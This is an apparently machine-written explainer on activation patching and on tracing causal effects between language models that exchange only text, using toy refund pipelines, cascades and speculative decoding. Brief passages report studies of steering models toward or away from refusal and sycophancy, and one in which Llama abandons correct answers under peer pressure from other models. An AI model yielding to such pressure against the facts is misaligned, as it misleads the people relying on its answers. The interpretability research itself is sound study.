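# Tracing Causes Between Language Models That Exchange Text: Where Activation Patching Stops and What Replaces It

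## What is activation patching, and what do models in a pipeline pass to each other?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a particular output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Most of this work concerns a single language model. But many systems now chain several model calls together, and each call usually passes only text to the next, without the internal numbers. Tracing a cause through such a chain therefore requires different experiments, whose vocabulary comes partly from patching and partly from the statistics of cause and effect.

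### From text to numbers and back

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. In an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), "beautiful" stays whole while "Leiden" splits into "Lei" and "den". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at every position, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector is a running sum, called the residual stream. Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions and feed-forward blocks process each position separately. An activation is any vector the model computes at a given layer and token position.

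After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each candidate for the next token a raw score, its logit. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which the text so far is "refund order please" and only four next tokens exist: "lookup_order" with a logit of 2.5, "escalate_case" with 1.35, "ask_clarify" with 1.0 and "deny_request" with −1.0. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

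p(token i) = exp(z(i)/T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, the four tokens have probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the most likely token's probability to 0.869, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 0.453.

The program still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely one. Sampling gives each token a share of the interval from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, then draws a random number and picks the token for the share it lands in. Here "lookup_order" has the share from 0 to 0.637, so a draw of 0.7 picks a different token and the agent escalates the case instead. The program then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation.

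Everything up to the probabilities is plain arithmetic, called the forward pass. With the same weights, the same input and the same numerical set-up it comes out the same each time, and chance enters only with the draw. (Hydari and Iqbal add a caveat for models behind a company's service, where batching and routing can shift the probabilities slightly before anyone draws anything.)

### One patching experiment

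Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure with a question about landmarks. It takes three runs of one model:

1. In the clean run the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right next word is "Paris". The researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the right answer becomes "Rome".
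3. In the patched run the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the output of a single attention head, the researcher overwrites the activation with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. The later layers compute onward from the replacement.

If the model's answer changes back to "Paris", the chosen component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest to map where that information sits in the network.

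The usual score starts from the logit difference, LD, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that LD is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2.25 in the patched run. The patch then recovers 5.25 of the 7-point gap between the clean and corrupted runs, for a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means full restoration. As *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes, the score can also exceed 1, when the patch raises LD above its clean value, or fall below 0, when the patch lowers LD below its corrupted value. Van Duijn and colleagues use the probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda prefer logits, partly because probabilities can hide components that push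 against the right answer.

Copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean one tests something different from copying them from the clean run into the corrupted one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a small circuit whose output needs both component A and component B. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the behavior. Restoring therefore shows which activations are sufficient to bring the behavior back, and corrupting shows which are necessary for it. Both tests cover only the difference between the two prompts. For example, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds the components that distinguish the two people, but not the ones that determine that the answer should be a country.

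How the researcher corrupts the prompt also affects the results considerably. Earlier work added random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name and found a clear peak of importance in the early-middle layers of GPT-2 XL. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in another landmark, the peak near layer 16 mostly vanished. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped landmark. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that don't occur in ordinary use. Replacing a message with one that no sender would write raises a similar concern.

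The causal interpretation of activation patching goes back to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). A drug may affect a patient directly, and also indirectly by causing headaches for which the patient takes aspirin. The aspirin is then a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 as mediators between a prompt and the model's gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1, which was about 92.6 here.

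They then split this effect into direct and indirect parts. To measure the direct effect, they change "nurse" to "man" but hold the mediator at its "nurse" value. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the word "nurse" and give only the mediator the value it would have had under "man", which is activation patching. On a related test with pronouns, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all of them.

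Vig and colleagues point out that researchers can run the same sentence through a network with and without an intervention, while a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it from that patient. The comparison is so clean because their outcome is a ratio of probabilities, which they read directly from the model without sampling any words.

Activation patching has three requirements that a chain of models mostly does not meet. The outcome must follow from one deterministic forward pass, so that any change is due to the patch. Token positions must match, because each activation belongs to a particular token. Zhang and Nanda, for example, swap in names of equal token length. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, cuts the saved activations to the length of the target and copies them only along the shared prefix. The researcher must also be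 able to read and overwrite the model's internals, which rules out any model that a company offers only through an interface. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the need for weights has kept such experiments mostly to small models and narrow tasks. Their review of the cognitive abilities of agents found that this kind of evidence was mostly missing.

### What crosses the text boundary

In a pipeline, the output of one model call becomes part of the input to another, or decides whether the other call happens at all. The sender is the model that writes a message, the receiver is the model that reads it, and the text boundary is the point between them where only text gets through. Some experimental designs pass activations instead, which is called latent communication. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that current interpretability methods suit such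 systems poorly because researchers developed them mainly for static models, whereas decisions in these systems build on each other over time. What crosses the text boundary depends on the kind of pipeline.

An agent scaffold, or harness, is ordinary code wrapped around a model. It assembles a prompt from instructions, the conversation so far and any retrieved documents, then calls the model. If the output is a tool call, such as a database lookup, the code runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. Only prompts, tool calls and tool results therefore pass between one model call and the next. Often the same model is the sender in one call and the receiver in the next, and even then it receives its earlier decision only as text.

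Patching works inside one such call. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) applied it to cases where a web agent made up a page element whose name began with "Search". Restoring the residual stream at layer 27 had the strongest effect on the probability of "Search", while attention and feed-forward outputs contributed only 0.075 and 0.067 on their own. This helps locate the mistake within the model but doesn't show how the mistake affected later calls.

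In a multi-agent system, several model-driven agents send each other messages. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) compared sequential systems, where each agent responds to the solutions before it, with debates before a judge and with groups in which everyone revises after reading everyone else. They sorted the contents of 41,330 exchanges into answers, reasoning, verification, references to another agent and statements that nothing had changed. Reasoning and answers were the most common. Verification appeared in roughly 30% to 44% of responses in debates but in about 1% or less in the simplest sequential design, so the same model sends different content depending on how the system is set up.

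Which agents read each message matters as much as what the message contains. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces a run in which five agents worked on a word problem about painting rooms. A math solver and an analyst saw only the question. A programming agent also saw the analyst's output, an inspector saw the outputs of the analyst and the programmer, and a final agent saw all four outputs. These connections show, without an experiment, that the math solver's text could affect the final answer but not the inspector's verdict.

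A cascade passes on much less. In the standard design, which Bouchard (2026) describes in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, a cheap model answers first, and if its confidence score falls below a threshold, the query goes to a more expensive model. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) writes this decision as a function that returns 0 for "answer" and 1 for "defer". The expensive model receives the original query but not the cheap model's answer, so the cheap model's internal computation can affect it only by moving the score across the threshold. Cascades also tend to be short. On five benchmarks, Bouchard's two-model cascades beat the best single model for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points, and allowing more models rarely helped.

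### Interventions, counterfactuals and a refund

Causal claims about any of these pipelines need a notation that includes randomness. A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes it from earlier variables and a noise term. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) describes language models this way, with the logits computed deterministically from the preceding text and the noise determining which token is sampled. The do-operator, written do(M = m), replaces the equation for M with the value m and leaves the other equations unchanged.

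Take a small invented pipeline. A triage agent reads a customer's request and sends a payment agent one of two messages, "refund allowed" or "refund not allowed". For the request in question it writes "refund allowed" with probability 0.2. A researcher then patches one activation inside the triage agent, using a value from a run on a request that clearly qualifies, and the probability rises to 0.6. The payment agent reads nothing but the message. It pays with probability 0.9 after "refund allowed" and 0.1 after "refund not allowed". Three equations describe this:

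- activation A = a(request)
- message M = f(A, noise 1)
- payment Y = g(M, noise 2)

The patch, do(A = a′), replaces the activation. The triage agent still writes its message as before, and the message can still vary by chance. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the same notation for interventions on any component of a network. Another possible intervention, do(M = "refund allowed"), gives the payment agent that fixed text regardless of what the triage agent would have written.

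Setting a message is different from observing one. "Refund allowed" would appear in the logs mostly alongside strong requests. If the payment agent could also read the customer's request, the payment rate in those logs would mix the effects of the message and the request. Setting the message by hand breaks its link to the request.

An intervention concerns a whole population of runs, while a counterfactual concerns one observed run. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) draws this distinction, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose that on Tuesday the triage agent wrote "refund not allowed" and the payment agent did not pay. Suppose also that when someone intervenes to set the message to "refund allowed", the payment agent pays nine times in ten. Whether it would have paid in Tuesday's run is a counterfactual question.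 Answering it requires more than that rate, because one has to work out what the noise in Tuesday's run could have been, keep it, and change only the message.

Suppose the payment agent's noise is a single random number between 0 and 1, and the agent pays if the number is below 0.1 after "refund not allowed" and below 0.9 after "refund allowed". It did not pay on Tuesday, so the number was at least 0.1. Given that, the probability that it would have paid after "refund allowed" is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. But the agent could instead pay after "refund allowed" whenever the number is 0.1 or more. The payment rate would still be 0.9, but the agent would then certainly have paid on Tuesday if the message had been "refund allowed". No experiment on payment rates can distinguish these two rules. Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that two causal models can make the same predictions about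 every intervention and still make different predictions about counterfactuals.

The patch's effect is easy to measure within the triage agent. If a single token decides between the two messages and the temperature is 1, a rise in probability from 0.2 to 0.6 means that the logit difference between them rose by about 1.8. A study of that model alone could report this number as its result. But the payment agent receives one sentence rather than the logit difference, and even after the patch, that sentence is "refund not allowed" four times in ten.

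## Why can a patch in one model not be carried into the next?

Three obstacles prevent us from carrying a patch from the triage agent into the payment agent, and discussions of agents often treat them as one. Discreteness means only a string of tokens passes between the agents. Randomness means the sender samples this string, so the same patch can lead to different strings. Mismatch means an activation saved from one model has no matching place in the other, because the models may differ in layers, vector length, token positions and vocabulary.

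### Identical models and zero temperature

*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes writing a message as a function from internal states to strings of tokens. Many different states can produce the same sentence, so a receiver cannot recover the state from the sentence. The paper's argument is theoretical, but a calculation shows the difference in scale. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, while a single activation of 2,048 16-bit numbers takes up 32,768 bits. The paper concludes that human language suits agents badly, but causal tracing requires only the weaker conclusion that a receiver cannot distinguish two patches that lead to the same message.

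Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the text is still discrete, and the small shifts from batching that Hydari and Iqbal mention can still change it. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) repeated identical runs of the small model Qwen3-0.6B with greedy decoding and got the same text on all 60 prompts. When they processed prompts in batches of four, 69% of 150 outputs differed from the ones they got by running each prompt alone. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Sindiramutty, 2026) describes the same dependence on batch size. A researcher who compares a patched run with an unpatched one should therefore run both the same way, or rounding differences may look like an effect of the patch.

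Activations can sometimes be copied between models with different weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) copies them from a specialized model into its base model while both read the same input, so every component has a counterpart and every position holds the same token. Two agents in a pipeline rarely meet these conditions. If they run the same weights, their layers, vector lengths and vocabulary match, and a vector from one would fit into the other. But the triage agent writes its sentence after one set of instructions, and the payment agent reads it after another, at different positions. Copying the vector across would also create a path that the pipeline doesn't have. Some systems do have such a path, and *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) patches one of them at the point where one agent's activations enter the other. In a pipeline that passes only text, even two copies of one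 model at temperature zero exchange only discrete tokens, and their positions still don't match.

### The same words can arrive as different tokens

Token positions can shift even when an agent reads its own earlier output, because a harness usually stores the conversation as text and the tokenizer splits that text again for every call. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Agent Lightning v1.0* while training agents by reinforcement learning, which requires the exact tokens that the model sampled. In their example, a model writes "having" as the two tokens "h" and "aving". The harness decodes them into text and places the text in the next prompt, where the tokenizer may split the word into "hav" and "ing". The text is identical, but an activation saved at "aving" no longer has a matching token. If the new split has more or fewer tokens than the old one, every later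 token also changes position.

Chat templates add to the drift. A template wraps each message in markers for roles and turns before the tokenizer processes it. Rendering a whole conversation at once can differ from rendering its parts and joining them, because the template may add line breaks between messages or omit markers. He et al. found that the template for Qwen models can remove a marker that opened the model's reasoning in an earlier turn.

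Output parsers extract tool calls from the raw output and may repair broken syntax or change the spacing before the harness receives them. If a patch only makes the sender drop a closing bracket, and the parser restores it, the patch does not change the next prompt.

Such breaks are common. In the coding-agent runs of He and colleagues, only 36% of rollouts stayed in one continuous piece, although sub-agents and summaries of long contexts also split some of them. Some training frameworks restore the match by splicing the originally sampled tokens back into the next prompt. He and colleagues object that the model did not generate its next response from this spliced prompt. The same objection applies to patching, because patching the receiver requires the token sequence it actually processed, which the sender's log may not contain.

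### Why a fixed message screens off the sender

The payment agent computes everything from its prompt. Once a researcher fixes the message, nothing that happened inside the triage agent can make a difference to the payment:

P(Y | do(M = m), do(A = a′)) = P(Y | do(M = m))

The refund pipeline has three equations, for the activation A, the message M and the payment Y. The activation appears only in the equation for the message, and do(M = m) deletes that equation. The payment then depends only on m and on the payment agent's own noise, which is independent of the triage agent. In causal inference terms, the message screens off the activation from the payment. After the message "refund allowed", for example, the payment agent pays nine times in ten, whether or not anyone patched the triage agent.

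If the payment agent also reads the customer's request, the equation still holds for any given request, because patching the triage agent does not change what the customer wrote. Logs that cover many requests are easier to misread. Even among runs with the same message, the triage agent's activations would help predict the payment, because both depend on the request.

Screening off requires that no other path connects the two models. The experiments in *Mind Viruses* (2026) come close to this condition because their agents interact only through a messaging tool. The agents often acted as if they shared a machine, until they failed to find the same files. A shared folder would have been a second path, as would a database the sender could edit or a website where it could click. The serving software can also create one. DroidSpeak, a system described in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*,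 saves time by reusing stored activations between models of the same architecture. If those activations come from a patched run, the patch can reach the receiver without passing through the message. As He and colleagues point out, a model called through an interface receives only its exact prompt, so it is ordinarily safest to hold the whole prompt fixed rather than the message alone.

In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) propose tracing "how representations propagate between agents", with activation patching as one of the tools. They hope to find attention heads that copy harmful content from a peer. Patching can find such a head inside the receiving model, but the head copies a word from the prompt, and the sender's activations affect it only by putting that word there. When models exchange only text, the proposal therefore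 requires a separate patching study of each model and a study of the messages between them.

### Inside one model, the cache carries the patch along

When a single model writes a long answer, a patch at one position still influences later positions even if every sampled token stays the same. The influence passes through the attention cache, which stores vectors called keys and values for every position. The patch changes these vectors in the layers above it, and attention reads them when the model processes later positions.

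In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) studied a customer-service agent that ran on Qwen3-32B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to detect whether the output of one tool call supplied an argument for a later one. Then they patched activations at the earlier call, using 80 pairs of cases that differed in one such dependency. The patch had a weak effect at the later call, which they had not patched: the probe's reading shifted there by up to 0.0082, with a confidence interval from 0.0055 to 0.0113. But the agent's next tool call never changed, on either Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.3-70B. A second model reading that call would therefore have received the same text with or without the patch.

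Rounding errors show the cache's role more plainly. Khan and R compared Qwen3-0.6B processing one token per pass with the same model checking several tokens per pass, which leaves slightly different numbers in the cache. In one test, they went back to single-token passes wherever the top two logits were close but left the cache unchanged. The text still differed from the reference on 58 of 100 prompts. When they first rebuilt the cache for the generated tokens with single-token passes, the text matched the reference on all 100. A text boundary normally forces this kind of rebuild, because the receiver starts with only the text.

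### Large shifts that change nothing and small ones that change everything

Under greedy decoding, a patch affects the text only if it changes which token comes out on top. Suppose that one token decides between the triage agent's two messages, and that a researcher tries two patches (the numbers are again invented):

| Run | Probability of "refund allowed" | Logit difference | Greedy message |
|---|---|---|---|
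| No patch | 0.20 | −1.39 | refund not allowed |
| Patch B | 0.49 | −0.04 | refund not allowed |
| Patch C | 0.51 | +0.04 | refund allowed |

Patch B moves the logit difference by 1.35, but the payment agent still receives the same sentence. Patch C moves it only 0.08 further, and the probability of payment rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Sampling at temperature 1 makes this threshold less sharp. Patch B then makes "refund allowed" more than twice as likely, but the change is visible only across many runs.

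The gap between the top two logits determines how large a disturbance can be without changing the text. A disturbance that moves no logit by more than ε can narrow the gap by at most 2ε, so the top token stays the same as long as the gap is larger than 2ε. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) extends this reasoning token by token, showing that two greedy runs stay identical as long as the gap is large enough at every step. The guarantee ends after the first difference because the two runs then continue from different text. Later tokens may differ simply because the model's input has changed.

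Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured how far a tiny disturbance can spread by running models with up to 7 billion parameters in two 16-bit number formats that round slightly differently. Between 49% and 100% of the greedy outputs differed, depending on the model and the task. For TinyLlama on math problems, the median gap between the top two tokens' scores was about 0.00001 at the point of divergence, and 30 of the 59 cases were exact ties. In outputs that agreed, the median gap at comparable points was about 5.9. The error accumulated over the model's 22 layers did not distinguish the steps where the token flipped from the steps where it didn't. After a token flipped, the texts diverged, and their lengths differed by 34 tokens on average. In Qwen2.5-3B, switching formats changed whether the final answer was correct on 19% of math problems.

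*Tree Speculative Decoding with In-Call KV Repair on a Commercial Static-Graph NPU* (2026) reports that changing the shape of the computation shifted numbers in the final layer by up to 0.81, or about 2%, without changing any tokens in short tests. But at another step, the top two logits were 0.0625 apart in each of two runs, and the runs chose opposite tokens.

Unchanged text is therefore weak evidence that a patched component does not matter, and changed text is weak evidence that it matters a lot. Scores taken before the text boundary can also mislead. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) examines steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations, and finds that multiple-choice scores and open-ended text can support different conclusions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervened on both the reasoning text and the activations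 of an agent moving through a grid. When they inserted reasoning text from a different decision, the agent's action followed the inserted text. Editing activations during the reasoning gave them only limited control over the action.

### Why gradients stop at the sampled token

Running a separate patched pass for every component takes a lot of computing time, so researchers often use an approximation called attribution patching. It takes the difference between the two activations and multiplies it by the gradient, the slope of the outcome score L with respect to the activation:

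estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all components. This works for a logit difference, which changes smoothly with the activation. Under greedy decoding, however, the chosen token stays the same as the logits shift and then switches abruptly, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the switch, where it is undefined. For the unpatched triage agent, the estimated effect of patch C on the payment would therefore be zero, even though the patch raises the probability of payment by 0.8.

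Sampling with a fixed random number has the same problem. If the draw is 0.3 and "refund allowed" occupies the first share of the interval, the message switches when its probability passes 0.3, and small changes elsewhere do nothing. Only the probability of each message changes smoothly. Reinforcement learning makes use of this with an identity for the average outcome:

∂E[Y]/∂a = E[Y · ∂ log p(M | a)/∂a]

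A researcher can multiply the outcome of each sampled run by the gradient of the message's log-probability, then average over runs, without passing a gradient through the receiver. The result estimates how a small patch would change the average outcome. It cannot be used to determine what a patch would have done in one particular run, and it can be a poor guide to the effect of a large patch.

### Cascades and speculative decoding

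In a standard cascade, the second model receives only the original query, so a patch in the first model can affect the final output only through the first model's answer or its decision to defer. The first model might defer, for example, when its confidence is below 0.7.

- If the cheap model defers both with and without the patch, the patch has no effect on the final answer's distribution, even if it raises the confidence from 0.20 to 0.69.
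- If it answers in both cases, the effect is whatever the patch does to its own answer.
- If the patch raises the confidence from 0.69 to 0.71, the cheap model's answer replaces the expensive model's. The size of the effect then depends on how much the two answers differ, which a study of the cheap model alone cannot show.

Some cascades also show the cheap model's answer to the expensive one. They then contain an ordinary text boundary as well.

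Speculative decoding also pairs a small model with a large one, to save time. The small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them in a single pass. If the draft model gives token x probability q(x) and the target model gives it p(x), the program accepts a proposed x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens where p(x) > q(x), in proportion to p(x) − q(x).

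Suppose the target gives "allowed" a probability of 0.6 and "not" 0.4, while the draft gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The program accepts "allowed" two times in three when the draft proposes it, which contributes 0.6 to the probability of "allowed" in the output. It always accepts "not", which contributes 0.1 to the probability of "not". In the remaining 0.3 of cases, it rejects "allowed" and replaces it with "not", the only token to which the target gives a higher probability than the draft does. The output probabilities are therefore 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the target's. Now suppose a patch changes the draft's probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5. The program always accepts "allowed", which contributes 0.5, and accepts "not" four times in five, which contributes 0.4. In the remaining 0.1 of cases, it replaces "not" with "allowed", so the output probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4.

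No patch to the draft model changes the output distribution. A token x is proposed and accepted with probability min(p(x), q(x)), and the replacement step adds exactly the probability needed to reach p(x). The patch does change the speed. In this example, it raises the share of proposals the program accepts from 70% to 90%. It can also change the text of a particular run, because the same random numbers may now lead to a different token.

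Khan and R note that this guarantee holds in exact arithmetic. When they checked four guessed tokens per pass under greedy decoding, 90 of 150 outputs differed from ordinary decoding. Their guesses came from repeated passages in the preceding text, not from a second model. When they gave every pass the same width, runs with and without guesses agreed on all 100 prompts, so the differences came from rounding, not from the content of the guesses. The guarantee also fails by design in faster variants that accept the target model's second choice, because a draft model can then influence the output.

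### A web agent that clicked on things that were not there

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that patching relies on three assumptions that agents tend to break. Localizability means that a few components or positions in a single step account for the behavior. Stationarity means that the baseline for comparison is stable, but an agent's prompt changes after every action. The closed-system assumption is that the outcome depends on the model alone, but a website can change between two visits even if the model's computation is identical. They grant that careful experiments with existing tools can give partial answers, but doubt that these will add up to a full explanation.

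The case study *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* tests this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it browses live websites. At each step the agent must choose from a list of available actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions referred to something not on the list, often an invented search box.

Patching gave a usable result within one step. For the invented "Search" elements, the researchers added noise to one part of the prompt and then restored the original activations piece by piece. With noise on the list of actions, the average probability of "Search" was 0.325, and restoring activations raised it by up to 0.36. With noise on the task description or on the start of the page-element name, the probability stayed near 0.68, and restoring activations raised it by less than 0.02. The list clearly contributed to the error, but the researchers could not tell from this experiment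 which of its properties were responsible. For valid actions, the list was not always the only source of the name. In about half of those steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover the name from its action history, which included its own earlier output as text.

The researchers could also change what the agent did by editing its activations. Adding a vector at layer 17 corrected 85% of the invented actions in their test and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. When they presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of structured data, the vector corrected only 58%.

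Patching between a valid run and a failed one required pairs of runs that differed in a single respect. The researchers tried to make such pairs by deleting the action the agent had correctly chosen and running the step again. The agent invented an action after only 38% of the deletions. After the rest, it presumably found another valid option, which left no error to trace.

The paired runs also diverged quickly. One step later, they chose the same action in only 28% of pairs, and the word overlap between their pages, on a scale from 0 to 1, had dropped from 1 to 0.52. Some of this was unavoidable, since deleting the chosen action forces the agent to do something else. Without a comparison between two unmodified runs, it is hard to tell how much of the rest came from the deletion rather than from chance or changes to the websites. Whatever the cause, the divergence creates the same problem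 for patching. At the first step, the two prompts differ by one missing list entry, so most of their tokens still line up. A step later, the two runs may be on different pages, and an activation saved on one page has no corresponding position on the other.

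## How can a patch's effect on a later model still be measured?

A researcher can patch the triage agent, let it write its message, give that message to an unmodified payment agent and record whether it pays. Over many runs, this measures the patch's effect on the payment. Only the message passes between the agents, since an activation from the triage agent has no corresponding place in the payment agent.

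### The composition formula

The formula comes from sorting the runs by message. When the triage agent is patched, it writes message m in a share P(M = m | do(A = a′)) of runs. Within that share, the average payment depends only on m, because a fixed message screens off everything inside the sender. Adding up over all messages gives

E[Y | do(A = a′)] = sum over m of P(M = m | do(A = a′)) · E[Y | do(M = m)]

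For the refund request, the patch raised the probability of "refund allowed" from 0.2 to 0.6, and the payment agent pays with probability 0.9 after that message and 0.1 after the other:

- without the patch: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- with the patch: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The patch therefore raises the payment rate by 0.32. With only two possible messages, this increase equals 0.4 × 0.8, because the patch raises the probability of "refund allowed" by 0.4, and sending that message instead of the other raises the probability of payment by 0.8.

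With more messages, the effect is the sum, over all messages, of the change in each message's probability times the payment rate after it. Suppose another patch only makes the triage agent write "refund approved" instead of "refund allowed". If the payment agent pays nine times in ten after either wording, the effect is zero, even though the patch changed what the triage agent writes.

If the payment agent also reads the customer's request, the researcher has to multiply the patch's effect on the message by the message's effect on payment for each request before averaging. In an invented example with two requests, the patch raises the probability of "refund allowed" by 0.8 on the first, but the payment agent ignores the message. On the second, the patch doesn't change that probability, but the message raises the payment rate by 0.8. The patch has no effect on payment in either case, but averaging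 each effect first and then multiplying would give 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

### Patching the sender

In practice the experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the unpatched triage agent on a request several times and save the messages.
2. Do the same with the patch in place.
3. Give each saved message to a fresh payment agent, in the exact prompt that the pipeline would build, and record the outcome.
4. Subtract the average outcome for the unpatched messages from the average for the patched ones.
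5. Repeat for other requests and average the differences.

Sampling produces each message as often as the sender would write it, so an experimenter doesn't need to list the possible messages or calculate their probabilities. The number of samples needed depends on how random both models' outputs are.

The researcher also has to decide how long to apply the patch, since a 200-token message takes 200 forward passes. A patch applied only while the model reads its prompt affects later tokens through the cache. Patching at every new token is a different and usually stronger intervention. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traces how steering continues to affect a model as it writes. For refusals, 8,000 of 194,117 candidate connections (about 4%) carried the effect through generation.

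Measuring a patch's effect on a shortcut, such as the sender's direct answer, instead of on the real message can mislead. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), setting three attention heads of Gemma-4-26B to zero reduced the accuracy of its direct answers on a matching task to chance. With those heads still at zero, the model was right 100% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. A sender that normally reasons before it writes could get around a patch in the same way, so a test on direct answers would overstate how much of the patch's effect reaches the receiver.

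An intervention may also change a model's internal scores without changing the text it writes. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) treats the two effects separately and reports human labels for Phi-4-mini's responses to safety prompts. The unmodified model refused in all 33 cases. It refused in 32 of 33 after an intervention on one attention head, and in 30 of 33 after an intervention on five heads in the same layer. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with 33 responses per condition the test could have missed a moderate effect.

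### Scoring a long message without sampling it

Long messages pose a further problem for the sender's half, because no single token shows whether a patch worked. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, looked for attention heads that control properties of a whole response, such as whether it is in verse. They asked a model the same question twice, once with an instruction to answer in prose and once in verse, and saved both responses. Then they ran the prose prompt again, gave one head the value it had under the verse prompt, and calculated

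score = log p(verse response | prose prompt, patched head) − log p(prose response | prose prompt, patched head)

Both responses already exist, so the model only assigns probabilities to their tokens, which involves no randomness. The formula leaves out the corresponding difference for the unpatched model, but this is the same for every head and would not change their ranking.

They used 50 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks (inducing refusals, reducing sycophancy and switching to verse) on three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. To test the rankings, they steered the top heads and let the models write freely. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged the responses and accepted only those that were fluent, relevant and had the intended property. Averaged over all settings, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by patching, 34% with heads chosen by probes and 27% with random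 heads. On new datasets, the success rate ranged from 10–30% for sycophancy to 40–80% for refusal. For some models and tasks, steering every head at once worked just as well.

The score compares two particular texts. If a patch made poems in general more likely without favoring the one poem in the dataset, the score would not show it. The steering test avoids this problem because the model writes its own text. The test also fits the composition formula, with the judge's verdict as the outcome, because steering can affect the verdict only through that text. The judge also receives the question and, for some tasks, the unsteered response, but steering changes neither. Replacing the judge with the payment agent would measure steering's effect on payments.

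### Patching the receiver while the message stays fixed

A researcher can study how the payment agent uses the message without running the triage agent. The payment agent reads "refund allowed" in one run and "refund not allowed" in another, and the researcher copies activations between the two runs. This is ordinary activation patching, with prompts that differ only in the message.

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, did this for a model under peer pressure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 400 multiple-choice humanities questions, all of which it got right with a probability above 0.8 when it saw only the question. In the pressured version, the prompt also contained arguments from three other models for one wrong answer, followed by a line stating that all three agreed. The three models had written these arguments in advance, under instructions to defend that answer.

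The arguments lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.764. The researchers then copied the residual stream at the last token position from the question-only run into the pressured run, one layer at a time:

| Layer patched | Probability of the correct answer regained |
|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | about 0 |
| 14 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 0.668 |
| 18 and above | about 0.74 (96.8% of the gap) |

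The near-complete recovery in late layers is weak evidence about the mechanism. The model's answer comes from the last position, so copying that position's activation at the final layer would restore the answer under any mechanism. The rise from layer 14 to layer 18 is more informative because it shows where the arguments' influence reaches the last position. Attention accounted for this rise. Patching only the attention output regained 0.230 at layer 14 and 0.547 at layer 17, while patching only the feed-forward output regained nothing measurable. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern in the same layers.

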